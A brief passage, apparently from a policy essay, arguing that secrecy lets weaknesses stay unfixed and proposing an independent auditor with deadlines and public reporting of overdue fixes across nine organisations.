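Secrecy also makes weaknesses easier to leave unfixed, because nobody outside knows about them. The region could give the full list to an auditor who doesn't work for any of the nine organisations, with a deadline for fixing each weakness, and publish how many are still open past their deadlines.
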